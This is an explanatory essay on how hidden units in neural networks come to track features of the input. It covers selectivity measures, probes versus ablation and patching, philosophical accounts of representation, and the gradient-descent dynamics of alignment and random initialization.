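# How hidden units in neural networks come to track features of the input

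## What it means for a unit to track a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". One or more hidden layers lie between the input and the output, each made up of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit with incoming weights w and bias b has the activation h = max(0, w·x + b) on an input x. A final set of weights, the readout, combines the activations of the last hidden layer into the output.

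Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones over a set of examples, and gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly changing every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Backpropagation finds those directions by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. The weights start at random values, and a single number, the seed, determines what those values are.

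Training examples specify inputs and desired outputs, but not what a hidden unit should respond to. Yet many units in trained networks respond to properties that a person can name, such as a curve in an image. An explanation of how this happens has to be clear about what "respond to" means, because researchers use such phrases for several different claims, some of which can be true of a unit while others are false.

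### The family-tree network

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave an early demonstration in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made backpropagation widely known. They trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same pattern of marriages and descent. Each fact was a triple made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for instance, the network had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

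The network had one input unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. The person units fed a group of six hidden units, the relationship units fed another six, and two more hidden layers led to the output. Only one person unit was on at a time, so the input didn't indicate that Colin was English or that he belonged to the youngest generation. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 possible triples, the weights into the six person-coding units showed that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position received nearly the same code, and the network applied what it had learned about one family tree to the other. It answered the four withheld triples correctly.

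This is unusually good evidence about what hidden units respond to. Only one person is active at a time, so the unit receives only the weight from that person and its own bias, and the diagram of weights therefore shows how it responds to every person. Rumelhart and colleagues also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. That gives some reason to think the nationality unit was useful to the network as well as correlated with nationality, though nobody removed the unit to see what would go wrong. The evidence on generalisation is weaker because it comes from only four triples.

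### Three meanings of "feature"

The abstract of the 1986 paper describes hidden units that "come to represent important features of the task domain". Features in this sense are properties of the people in the family trees, but many later papers use the word for something inside the network. In the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams collects passages that switch between the two senses, including some from a well-known paper on image networks in which "features are connected by weights" but neurons also recognise "dog related features". Philosophers of mind call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* because it separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which of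 its parts do the representing.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things in a network that could track a feature: single neurons, directions in activation space, the elements of a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit. The activations of a layer with 500 units form a point in a 500-dimensional space. A property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space, and moving the point in that direction can change the activations of many units at once.

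"Feature" can also mean whatever the output depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) combines all three ideas by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition excludes structures that merely correlate with a concept. However, it also makes it true by definition that the network uses its features, when this should be tested by experiment.

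From here on, a feature is a property of the input that can be stated without reference to the network, such as "contains a curve" or "is French text". A line in activation space that corresponds to a feature is a feature direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a remaining difficulty, which is deciding which properties should count. If any function of the input counts, then so does "cat or car", and every unit trivially tracks something. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network learns before any chemist does. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, which is a serious problem when asking whether units track features,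 because the definition assumes part of the answer. The practical remedy is to name the feature before looking at the unit.

### Correlation and selectivity

A unit tracks a feature if its activation varies reliably with the feature over a stated set of inputs. The same unit can track a feature over one set but not another. For example, a unit that responds to orange patches tracks butterflies in a set of photographs of butterflies and aeroplanes, but no longer does if photographs of oranges are added.

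Suppose that a feature is present in 10 of 100 inputs, and that a unit fires on all 10 and also on 10 of the other 90. The correlation between unit and feature is 0.67, which most people would call strong. Yet half of the unit's firing is on inputs without the feature. Other common measures give other numbers for the same unit:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | firing and feature over all 100 inputs | 0.67 |
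| Precision | share of firings on which the feature is present | 0.50 |
| Recall | share of inputs with the feature on which the unit fires | 1.00 |
| Informedness | recall minus the share of other inputs on which the unit fires | 0.89 |
| Class-conditional selectivity | difference between mean activation with and without the feature, divided by their sum | 0.80 |

Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to one feature and not to others, and measures of it differ most when the feature is rare. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They tested about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 images that it labelled correctly. One unit looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs and its class-conditional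 selectivity was 0.92. But there were 1,241 Monarch images in total, and the unit did not fire at all on 72 of them. When Gale and colleagues set the activation threshold where informedness was highest, more than 99% of the images above it did not show Monarchs.

This result is largely due to the rarity of Monarch images. A unit that stayed silent on nine tenths of the non-Monarch images would still fire on about 72,000 of them, and on at most 1,241 Monarchs. So the result shows that this unit does not detect butterflies by itself, but a later layer that adds up evidence from many units could still use its output. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in other images.

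A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit to several unrelated ones. Both terms describe a unit's responses without explaining their cause. In the example of the 100 inputs, which term applies depends on the ten extra firings. Suppose the feature is "cat face". If the extra firings are all on car fronts, the unit is polysemantic. If they are on foxes and small dogs, the unit may be monosemantic for a broader feature that the observer has named too narrowly. Elhage and colleagues report that many units in the early layers of an image network, such as curve detectors, cleanly match one feature, but that very few units in large language models do.

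Finding polysemantic units also depends on the measure. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ranked the units of the language model GPT-2 by their activation on positive and on negative film reviews. The top 30% for one class shared more than 60% of its members with the top 30% for the other, where chance would give about 30%. But ranking by raw activation favours units that activate strongly on every text, and positive and negative film reviews have much in common, so the overlap mainly shows that a high rank is poor evidence of selectivity. A more informative finding was that texts about different concepts tended to produce activations in different ranges within a single unit, a distinction that is lost when the unit is described only as on or off.

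### What the layer contains and what the network uses

A feature is decodable from a layer if a second, simple model, called a probe, can predict it from the layer's activations. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations. The restriction to simple probes is essential because it excludes information that is present but hard to extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses the standard example, the retina. The retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting that identity takes a good deal of further processing.

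A feature can be decoded from a group of hidden units even when no single unit tracks it well. Another network in the 1986 paper is an example small enough to check by hand. It learned to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about the middle, which is true of 8 of the 64 possible rows. Training produced two hidden units whose input weights were equal in size but opposite in sign. Both units stay off for a symmetrical row, and exactly one comes on for any other row. Reversing an asymmetrical row switches which unit comes on, so each unit comes on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical rows. Either unit alone has a correlation of only 0.33 with asymmetry, but the sum of the two activations gives the right answer for every row.

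Testing whether a network uses a unit requires an intervention, because the question is causal. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring the change in the output. In experiments described in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), silencing a single unit usually had little effect on an image classifier's accuracy, and a unit's selectivity for a class of images bore little relation to the damage caused by removing it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects that overall accuracy hides the effect, because selective units matter for particular classes. The objection is correct but limited, since the correlation between selectivity and the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class was significant but weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered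 harmful*, also point out that the class most affected is not always the one that activates the unit most.

Leavitt and Morcos also saw that ablation tests how a trained network depends on a unit, but cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks largely did not need class selectivity, and that some performed better under the penalty. This is strong evidence about selectivity for the labeled classes, but little about units for curves or edges, which the penalty did not target.

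*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a feature can be hard to decode from activations that affect a network's answer, and easy to decode from activations that don't. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network has a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus an extra token from which it reads out the answer. They trained linear probes to read the count from the tokens. They also used activation patching, which here meant copying a single token from the run on one image into the run on another. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from a token on a shape. Yet copying that token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two, even though it replaced a token that was already on a shape. In the final layers, probes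 exceeded 90% accuracy on the same kind of token, but copying it did not change the answer.

The readout uses only the extra token, and by the final layers a shape's token has little or no opportunity left to influence it, so it is not very surprising that the shapes' tokens are inert there. The extra token gives stronger evidence that a probe can read a feature from a token even where patching that token doesn't change the answer. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it altered the answer only in the final layers. These results come from one network and 20 pairs of simple images.

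Studies of other networks support the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides the internal components that a probe relies on into those that also affect the model's behaviour and those that only the probe uses. Removing the shared components flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random ones. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a network for Sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles, linear probes could read many task variables, but deleting the directions they had found did about as much harm as deleting random ones. The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on what is measured. In the same study, entirely deleting one of the network's two internal states cut the rate of valid paths by 32.5% but barely changed the accuracy of individual output tokens, so a researcher who measured only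 token accuracy would have concluded that the network barely used that state.

### When an activation represents something

In machine learning, "representation" often just means the activations of a hidden layer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that under this usage, anything causally relevant between input and output counts as a representation, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". Baker and colleagues distinguish representation as information, as usable information, and as information in actual use. They hold that each notion suits some research, but accept that under the loosest one, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

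The philosophical case against treating correlation as enough for representation is that it leaves no room for error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, restate Jerry Fodor's version of this argument, known as the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, and a horse in poor light sometimes triggers the state that dogs trigger, then the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", and it was never wrong. AlexNet's butterfly unit raises the same problem, because its activations alone can't settle whether it is a Monarch detector with an enormous number of false alarms or a faultless detector of some pattern that Monarchs share with many other things.

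According to one family of replies, teleosemantics, a state represents whatever its history has given it the function of indicating. For animals, that history is evolution. Donald Davidson's thought experiment of Swampman, an exact copy of a person assembled by accident in a lightning strike, poses a difficulty for this view because Swampman has the person's brain states but no history. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer, that learning from feedback can also supply a function. This suits neural networks, since gradient descent changed each weight according to its effect on the loss. But it does not remove the ambiguity. If "Monarch" and "orange with black veins" picked out the same training images, firing on either would have lowered the loss equally.

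In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the philosophical demands into criteria experimenters can apply. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information in its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. Probes test the first criterion, and interventions test the other two. Experimenters can erase the information and see whether performance drops, or change what the activation encodes and see whether later layers treat the input accordingly. Some interpretability researchers have adopted these criteria, for example in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

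Yetman keeps the criteria of information and use, adds that the state must support robust behaviour across a range of tasks, and drops the criterion of misrepresentation. He argues that accuracy and success do not always coincide. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works perfectly well for a driver who stays on them. This is a reason not to use misrepresentation to explain failure, but the criterion also makes it possible to test claims about what a unit represents. Without some standard of error, every false alarm counts as correctly detecting a wider property, and the claim that a unit represents butterflies becomes impossible to refute.

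A unit tracks a feature if it covaries reliably with that feature over a stated set of inputs, which is a weaker requirement than representing it. A hidden unit in an untrained network can track a feature by accident, because its random weights already make it some function of the input. Baker and colleagues describe several notions of representation, and on the loosest, any non-constant function of the data represents the data. Untrained units do not yet represent anything on Shea's account, because no feedback has acted on them.

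## How gradient descent turns a unit towards a feature

If a unit starts with random weights and ends up tracking curves or French text, the weight updates must have caused the change. The formula for a single update explains a good part of how they do this.

### The update of one unit

In a network with one layer of ReLU units, no biases and a single output, a unit with incoming weights w and readout weight a has the activation h = max(0, w·x) on input x and adds a × h to the output. For a training example with desired output y, the error is e = y − f(x), where f(x) is the network's output. The error is positive when the output is too low. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the training examples.

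The chain rule splits the effect of w on the loss into three factors. The loss changes with the output at the rate −e. The output changes with the unit's activation at the rate a. The activation changes with the incoming weights at the rate x when the unit is on, and not at all when it is off. Gradient descent moves against the product of these factors, so with a learning rate η the update is

change in w = η × a × average of (e × x where the unit is on, 0 where it is off).

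The same reasoning gives the update of the readout weight:

change in a = η × average of (e × h).

In a gradient descent step, each example that switches the unit on adds a multiple of its input to the unit's incoming weights. If the readout weight is positive, the step adds inputs on which the output is too low and subtracts inputs on which it is too high. Whatever these two groups of inputs have in common cancels, so the weights move in the direction of the difference between them.

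Suppose the inputs have two pixels, and the network's output is too low by 1 on the input (1, 1) and too high by 1 on the input (1, 0). A unit with incoming weights (0.5, 0.1) and readout weight 1 is on for both. The average of error times input is [(1, 1) − (1, 0)]/2 = (0, 0.5), so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.2 changes the incoming weights to (0.5, 0.2). The weight from the first pixel, which is on in both inputs, stays the same, while the weight from the second pixel, which is on in only one, doubles. A readout weight of −1 would have reversed the change and given (0.5, 0).

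The unit turns towards whatever property correlates with the remaining error across the inputs that activate it, even though no term in the formula refers to a particular feature. If other units have already removed an error, that error doesn't affect the update, so how one unit changes depends on what the rest of the network has learned. A unit that is off for every example doesn't change.

When all the weights start very small, the network's output is close to zero and the error is nearly the same as the label, so for a while each unit moves as if the others did not exist. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that, when the training inputs are at right angles to one another, every unit first turns towards an average of label times input over inputs that activate it. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) calls this early alignment and illustrates it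 with a two-layer ReLU network whose units pointed in only three directions after 3,000 iterations.

Early alignment doesn't always give each unit its own feature. In the network studied in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), both units first align with the same direction, a bisector, and only then grow. An average over many examples can easily fall between several useful directions.

### Every unit ends near one of two directions

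In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) followed how units turn between random initialization and a good fit, in a setting simple enough for a complete proof. The inputs are random vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates. The target function, called a teacher in this literature, is y = β θ·x, where θ is a vector of length 1 and β is a positive number. The only feature that matters is therefore how far an input lies along θ. The network has m ReLU units without biases and divides its summed output by √m. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example at a time from a fixed training set and updates both layers, without weight decay or other explicit regularization.

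Ordinary linear regression would solve this problem at once. Tsikouras and colleagues chose it because the hidden layer can solve it in many ways, and they wanted to know which solution SGD finds.

The different solutions come from the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Two units that point in opposite directions, with equal strength and opposite readout signs, together compute a linear function. (The strength of a unit is the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its readout weight. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the function unchanged.) In a network with just two units, an exact fit requires one to point along θ and the other along −θ. With four units, two opposite pairs can lie on lines tilted to either side of θ, so that their sideways parts cancel. If the tilt is 60 degrees, each unit needs twice the strength that it would need if it pointed along θ or −θ.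 Any tilt below 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many exact fits in which no unit is aligned with the teacher. Three units are not enough for such a fit, although one of the three can point the wrong way along the teacher's line.

These unaligned fits have zero error on every input, so the update formula gives zero change, and SGD would stay at any of them if it started there. The loss, the learned function and the gradient outer product (a summary of the input directions to which the output is sensitive) are identical for all the exact fits, so none of them is a reason to expect aligned units. If SGD does produce aligned units, the explanation must be the path that the weights take.

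Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, in a network with two or more hidden units, if the weights start small enough and the training set is large enough, then with high probability gradient descent brings every unit close to θ or −θ and keeps it there until the network fits the teacher well, on new inputs as well as on the training set. Units with positive readout weights go to θ and those with negative ones to −θ. A small number ε sets the accuracy. The final error is at most proportional to ε, and the largest angle between a unit and its target direction is at most proportional to ε log(1/ε), while the starting strength of each unit is proportional to ε⁴. Halving the guaranteed error requires starting strengths sixteen times smaller and, up to logarithmic factors, about four times as many examples and eight times as many steps.

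Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) had already proved in *When Both Layers Learn* that, in a network with two units, the units align and the network converges. Their proof needed less data and placed fewer restrictions on the starting weights. But two units have to align to reach zero error. The result for wider networks tells us more about features, because there SGD reaches an arrangement that isn't needed for zero error.

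### The alignment phase, with numbers

While the output is negligible, the error equals the label, and a unit moves by the average of β(θ·x)x over the inputs that activate it. The unit's direction determines which inputs those are but doesn't affect the average, so a unit at right angles to the teacher gets the same update as one that is almost aligned with it. The average stays the same because the inputs are symmetric: whenever x activates the unit, −x does not, and (θ·x)x is the same for both. The average over all inputs is βθ, and the active half contributes exactly half of it.

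Let r be the size of a unit's readout weight, and let c be the component of its incoming weights along the direction it is heading for, which is θ or −θ. The two updates become approximately

new r = r + (τ/2)c

new c = c + (τ/2)r

where τ is a normalised learning rate, equal to ηβ/√m. Each quantity feeds the other. A larger readout weight strengthens the pull on the incoming weights, and a unit that already leans the right way is more active when the label has the matching sign, which makes its readout weight grow faster.

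Adding and subtracting the two equations gives two independent equations. The growing mode g = (r + c)/2 is multiplied by 1 + τ/2 at each step, and the shrinking mode (r − c)/2 by 1 − τ/2. The average update to the part of the incoming weights at right angles to θ is zero, so that part stays at about its starting size.

For example, a unit might start with readout size 1, incoming weights of length 1 and a component of 0.2 towards the teacher, all in multiples of the tiny starting scale. Its angle to the teacher is then about 78 degrees, and it has a growing mode of 0.6, a shrinking mode of 0.4 and a sideways part of 0.98. At τ = 0.01 the growing mode is multiplied by 1.005 per step, so it takes about 462 steps to grow tenfold, to 6.0. By then the shrinking mode has fallen to 0.04. The component towards the teacher is the growing mode minus the shrinking mode, which is now about 5.97, while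 the sideways part is still 0.98. The cosine of the angle has therefore risen from 0.2 to about 0.99.

A unit that starts with a component of −0.2, leaning slightly away from the teacher, has a growing mode of 0.4. Its component becomes positive after about 41 steps, and from then on it aligns like the other unit, only later and with less strength:

| Step | Cosine, unit starting at 0.2 | Its strength | Cosine, unit starting at −0.2 | Its strength |
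|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 250 | 0.90 | 4.9 | 0.78 | 2.4 |
| 462 | 0.99 | 36.6 | 0.97 | 16.5 |

The ratio of the strengths is 2.2 at step 462 and approaches 2.25, the square of 0.6/0.4. Strength depends on the square of g because the readout weight and the incoming weights both grow in proportion to g.

The sideways part never shrinks in this calculation, so the unit aligns only because the part along θ grows. The weights therefore have to start small, so that they can grow many times over before the network's output becomes large enough to change the error. In the same calculation, a unit with r = 1 and c = −1 never turns round, because its growing mode is zero. Tsikouras and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no unit starts with a cosine below −0.5. The assumption was stricter than necessary in experiments, since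 all 20 runs still aligned and fitted the teacher when every unit started with a cosine between −0.9 and −0.6.

### The growth phase and the division of strength

Once the units have grown enough to affect the output, they share an error and no longer move independently. Let P be the total strength of the units heading for θ, divided by √m. An exact fit with aligned units needs P = β, and P follows approximately

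new P = P + (τ/β)P(β − P).

P grows logistically, almost exponentially at first and then more slowly as the error disappears. With β = 1 and τ = 0.01, P takes about 920 steps to rise from 0.01 to 0.99. The units moving towards −θ follow the same equation.

The hardest part of the proof is showing that this growth does not undo the alignment. Units near −θ have little effect on those near θ, because almost no input activates both. Interactions among units near the same direction tend on average to reduce the angles. The remaining error also keeps pulling each unit towards its direction, but this pull weakens as P approaches β and can reverse slightly if P overshoots. For the later part of training, the proof therefore bounds the total drift that can build up before the network fits.

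Units aligned with θ can divide the required strength among themselves in any proportions. The second theorem of Tsikouras and colleagues states that the starting weights determine this division. A unit's share of the strength on its side is close to the square of its initial growing mode, divided by the sum of those squares over all units on that side. If the two units in the table were the only ones turning towards θ, they would end with about 69% and 31% of the strength. SGD fixes these shares during alignment, and they hardly change afterwards because the units all grow at nearly the same rate.

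The experiments agree well with both theorems. In 20 runs at each width (4, 16 and 64), with 20-dimensional inputs, all the units aligned before the network fitted the teacher. The typical error in the predicted shares was at most about 9%, well below the error from assuming equal shares. In a run with 1,000 units, the largest angle stayed below 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from step 4,340 onwards, and the loss fell below one millionth at step 6,440. However, the phases overlapped, because the total strength began growing before the last units had aligned.

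The theorems cover a finite number of training steps, and longer training can spoil the result. When Tsikouras and colleagues added random noise to the labels, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest angle was only 0.03 radians at step 10,000. By step 200,000, the network had begun to fit the noise and the largest angle had reached 0.43 radians, or about 25 degrees. The division of strength barely changed. The update formula would predict the larger angle, because after the network has learned the teacher, noise is the only error left to change the units' weights.

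### Why directions can settle before the loss falls

The direction of a weight vector depends on the ratios between its components, while the loss depends on their absolute size. Gradient descent can therefore turn a unit almost all the way towards a feature while the unit's output is still too small to reduce the loss much. Suppose the unit starting at 0.2 initially has a millionth of the strength the task requires. After 462 steps it has nearly finished turning, but it has only about 37 millionths of the required strength. If all the units behaved like this one, the loss would have fallen by less than a hundredth of one percent.

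Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this the silent alignment effect. They analysed a two-layer linear network learning a linear target of size s from initial weights of scale σ. The incoming weights of every hidden unit approximately align with the target direction within a time of about 1/s, whatever the value of σ. The loss begins to fall noticeably only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), because the weights must first grow from their small initial values. With s = 1, these times are about 1 and 4.6 for σ = 0.1, and about 1 and 13.8 for σ = 0.001.

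For networks with nonlinear units, Atanasov and colleagues measured the tangent kernel, which records how much a small gradient step on one input would change the output for another. They trained a ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss only began to change at about time 300. The order was the same in a residual network trained on 100 small photographs. This is good evidence that the network reorganises before the loss changes noticeably, but the kernel sums over all the weights, so the result doesn't show that any single unit had come to track a feature.

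Atanasov and colleagues also restricted the data by whitening the images, which means transforming them so that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. On such data, the early pull points towards a mixture of the target direction and the directions of greatest variance, so the units have to turn again as the loss falls. When Tsikouras and colleagues gave the inputs unequal variances, units first turned towards the mixture and later rotated towards θ. Depth also weakens the separation between alignment and fitting. In linear networks with three or more layers, the two times grow in the same way as the starting weights shrink, although alignment still came first in the simulations. In real networks, then, units may be learning features while the loss is flat, and those features may still be changing as it falls.

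### What a single gradient step achieves

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied how much one gradient step accomplishes. They took the step on the first layer of a two-layer network, with the readout weights fixed at random values, and then fitted a new readout on fresh data. Their analysis applies when the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of units are all large and of comparable size.

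They found that the step changes every unit's incoming weights along nearly the same direction, the average of label times input. The size and sign of each unit's change are proportional to its readout weight. The shared direction lines up with the linear part of the target, the part that a weighted sum of the inputs can capture. If the step is below a certain size, the new direction is lost among the random weights.

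The size of the step also affects whether the change is useful. A small step always improves predictions compared with random hidden units, as long as the target and the nonlinearity both have a linear part. But it moves each unit only slightly from its starting point, and Ba and colleagues prove that the resulting network cannot outperform the best linear model of the inputs. A step that grows with the square root of the number of units changes the incoming weights by about as much as their starting size. For some targets, the network can then learn nonlinear structure that a wide range of methods with fixed features cannot learn from the same amount of data. One step is thus enough for a limited kind of feature learning, in which all the units have moved along a single direction and different units do not yet track different features.

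Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, did a similar calculation for networks with many layers but no nonlinearity. One gradient step makes every layer more sensitive to a direction related to the target. The effect grows quickly with depth, with relative sizes of 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers. This added sensitivity improves predictions only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction that matters for the target. If they vary equally in all directions, the features learned in one step never do better than a well-tuned linear regression on the raw inputs.

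In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) analyse a favourable case. Each input has many coordinates, and each coordinate is a noisy copy of one of a few hidden yes-or-no variables, much as the activity of many genes may reflect a few biological programmes. The label can be any function of the hidden variables, which are features in the sense used here, and the network is not given their values. They prove that one gradient step on the first layer, followed by training the readout, is enough to learn the label, and that the number of examples needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of coordinates. However, the proof needs an unusual nonlinearity, a polynomial whose degree is at least 8 for three hidden variables and at least 1,024 for ten. It also shows only that a readout can compute the label from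 the hidden layer, not that any one unit tracks any one hidden variable.

### How the error signal reaches deeper layers

Each unit's update is multiplied by its readout weight. If the readout weights start at random, each update is initially a random multiple of a useful one, and a unit whose readout weight has the wrong sign moves the wrong way. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, describes how training overcomes this problem. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but predicts new ones correctly only much later.

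Tian divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. In the first, lazy learning, the hidden units' weights barely change from their random starting values, and the readout learns to fit the training examples from the units' outputs. By the end of this stage, the network has memorised its training set and the readout weights are no longer random. A unit that is more active for a certain answer now has a larger weight to that answer, so the error signal passing back through these weights carries information about the labels.

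The next stage is independent feature learning, in which the signal to each unit depends on the labels and that unit's own activation, and hardly at all on the other units. Tian proves that gradient descent then changes the unit's weights to increase a quantity he calls an energy, which is high when the unit's activation varies strongly with the correct answer. The peaks of the energy are the features that units can learn. In modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, each peak is a wave of a single frequency. A unit that was slightly correlated with the answer by chance becomes strongly correlated with it.

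In interactive feature learning, the units have changed enough to affect one another. Two units with similar activations receive signals that make them less similar. Features the network has already learned no longer contribute to the error, so peaks remain only at the features it hasn't learned. This stage therefore provides a mechanism for making different units learn different features, which a single gradient step lacks.

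One difficulty is that the error signal should vanish once the readout fits the training examples perfectly. Weight decay, a steady shrinking of all the weights like the one in the family-tree network, prevents a perfect fit, and Tian shows that the small remaining error moves the hidden units in the right direction. He tested this on addition modulo 71, with 2,048 hidden units and 40% of all possible sums as training examples. The network generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Another remedy is a large learning rate, which can let the hidden units learn enough from the signal before it fades. Starting the readout weights at zero also speeds up feature learning, because the early signal then contains no random part.

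Tian extends the account to networks with several hidden layers. The readout again learns first, using the random features of the top hidden layer, and a useful error signal then passes down through the layers below. Those layers still have random weights, which on average preserve the form of the signal, although units that are off remove some examples from it. The bottom layer learns features first because it is the first to receive both a useful signal and a meaningful input, the data itself. The next layer can then build on these features instead of random ones, and learning moves upwards. On this account, residual connections, which carry activations past a layer, help because they give the lower layers a more direct copy of the error signal.

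This extension is much less well established than the two-layer results. Tian argues that the upper layers do not learn at first because their input is random noise, but the readout could not fit the training examples if the top layer's activations were only noise. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's linear networks, the deeper layers change more than the earlier ones in the first step. A nonlinear network loses more information in its random layers than a linear one, so each account may be right for its own kind of network. The order in which layers learn probably depends on the architecture and the starting weights.

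### How far the proofs are from a large model

The theorem of Tsikouras and colleagues requires a linear target, Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer without biases and very small starting weights. With inputs from other symmetric distributions, the units still aligned and the network fitted the teacher in every run, which makes sense because the constant pull depends only on symmetry and equal variance. With larger, standard random starting weights, the units did not align and no run fitted the teacher in the time allowed. Tian's description of the energy peaks applies to tasks with the structure of modular addition, and he does not calculate how long each stage lasts.

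A large language model differs in nearly every respect from the two-layer ReLU networks in the proofs. It has many layers, its inputs are sequences of words with very unequal frequencies, and its target is far from linear. According to *Compressive Sensing*, the extension of early alignment to deeper networks seems to be "widely open". The update formula still holds exactly for plain gradient descent in any such model. For a unit in a deep network, the backpropagated signal replaces the error times the readout weight, and the activations of the layer below replace x. But the proofs cannot guarantee that the pull on each unit keeps a constant direction, because the layers above and below it are changing at the same time.

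Measurements on trained networks offer some indirect support. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that in most hidden layers, training aligns the directions in which activations vary most, the directions that the weights amplify, and the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. They found this pattern in the last two layers of an image classifier, ResNet18, and expect it to hold only partly in many other layers. They attribute it to a balance between weight decay and SGD noise late in training, which is a different mechanism from early alignment. The pattern also describes whole layers, so most of a layer's activity can lie along the directions that matter for the task while each of those directions is spread over hundreds of units.

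## What the random starting weights decide

The update formula gives the change in a unit's weights at each step, but the outcome also depends on where the weights start. Random starting weights make the units of a layer different from one another. Their size determines how far the weights move during training, and their directions influence which feature each unit ends up tracking.

### Breaking the symmetry between units

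Suppose two units in the same layer start with the same incoming weights and the same readout weight. They have the same activation on every input, so every quantity in the update formulas is the same for both. They therefore receive the same change and remain identical after every training step. However long training lasts, the pair can compute only what a single unit with twice the readout weight could. If all 500 units of a layer start out identical, the whole layer can do no more than one unit. Starting every weight at zero is worse, because the updates to the incoming and readout weights are then both zero.

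Different readout weights are enough to separate the units. In the earlier two-pixel example, reversing the sign of the readout weight reversed the change in the incoming weights.

In *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019) tested how much variety a network needs at the start. They filled the hidden layer of a two-layer network with copies of a smaller number of random units, gave the copies different random readout weights, and trained the network on images of handwritten digits. The number of distinct units at the start was the best predictor of accuracy. Adding copies helped small networks, but the benefit soon levelled off, and very wide layers of copies did worse. This is probably because copies of a unit are active for the same inputs, so the first training step moves them all along a single line. When they made 1% of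 each starting weight independent noise, the disadvantage of copying disappeared.

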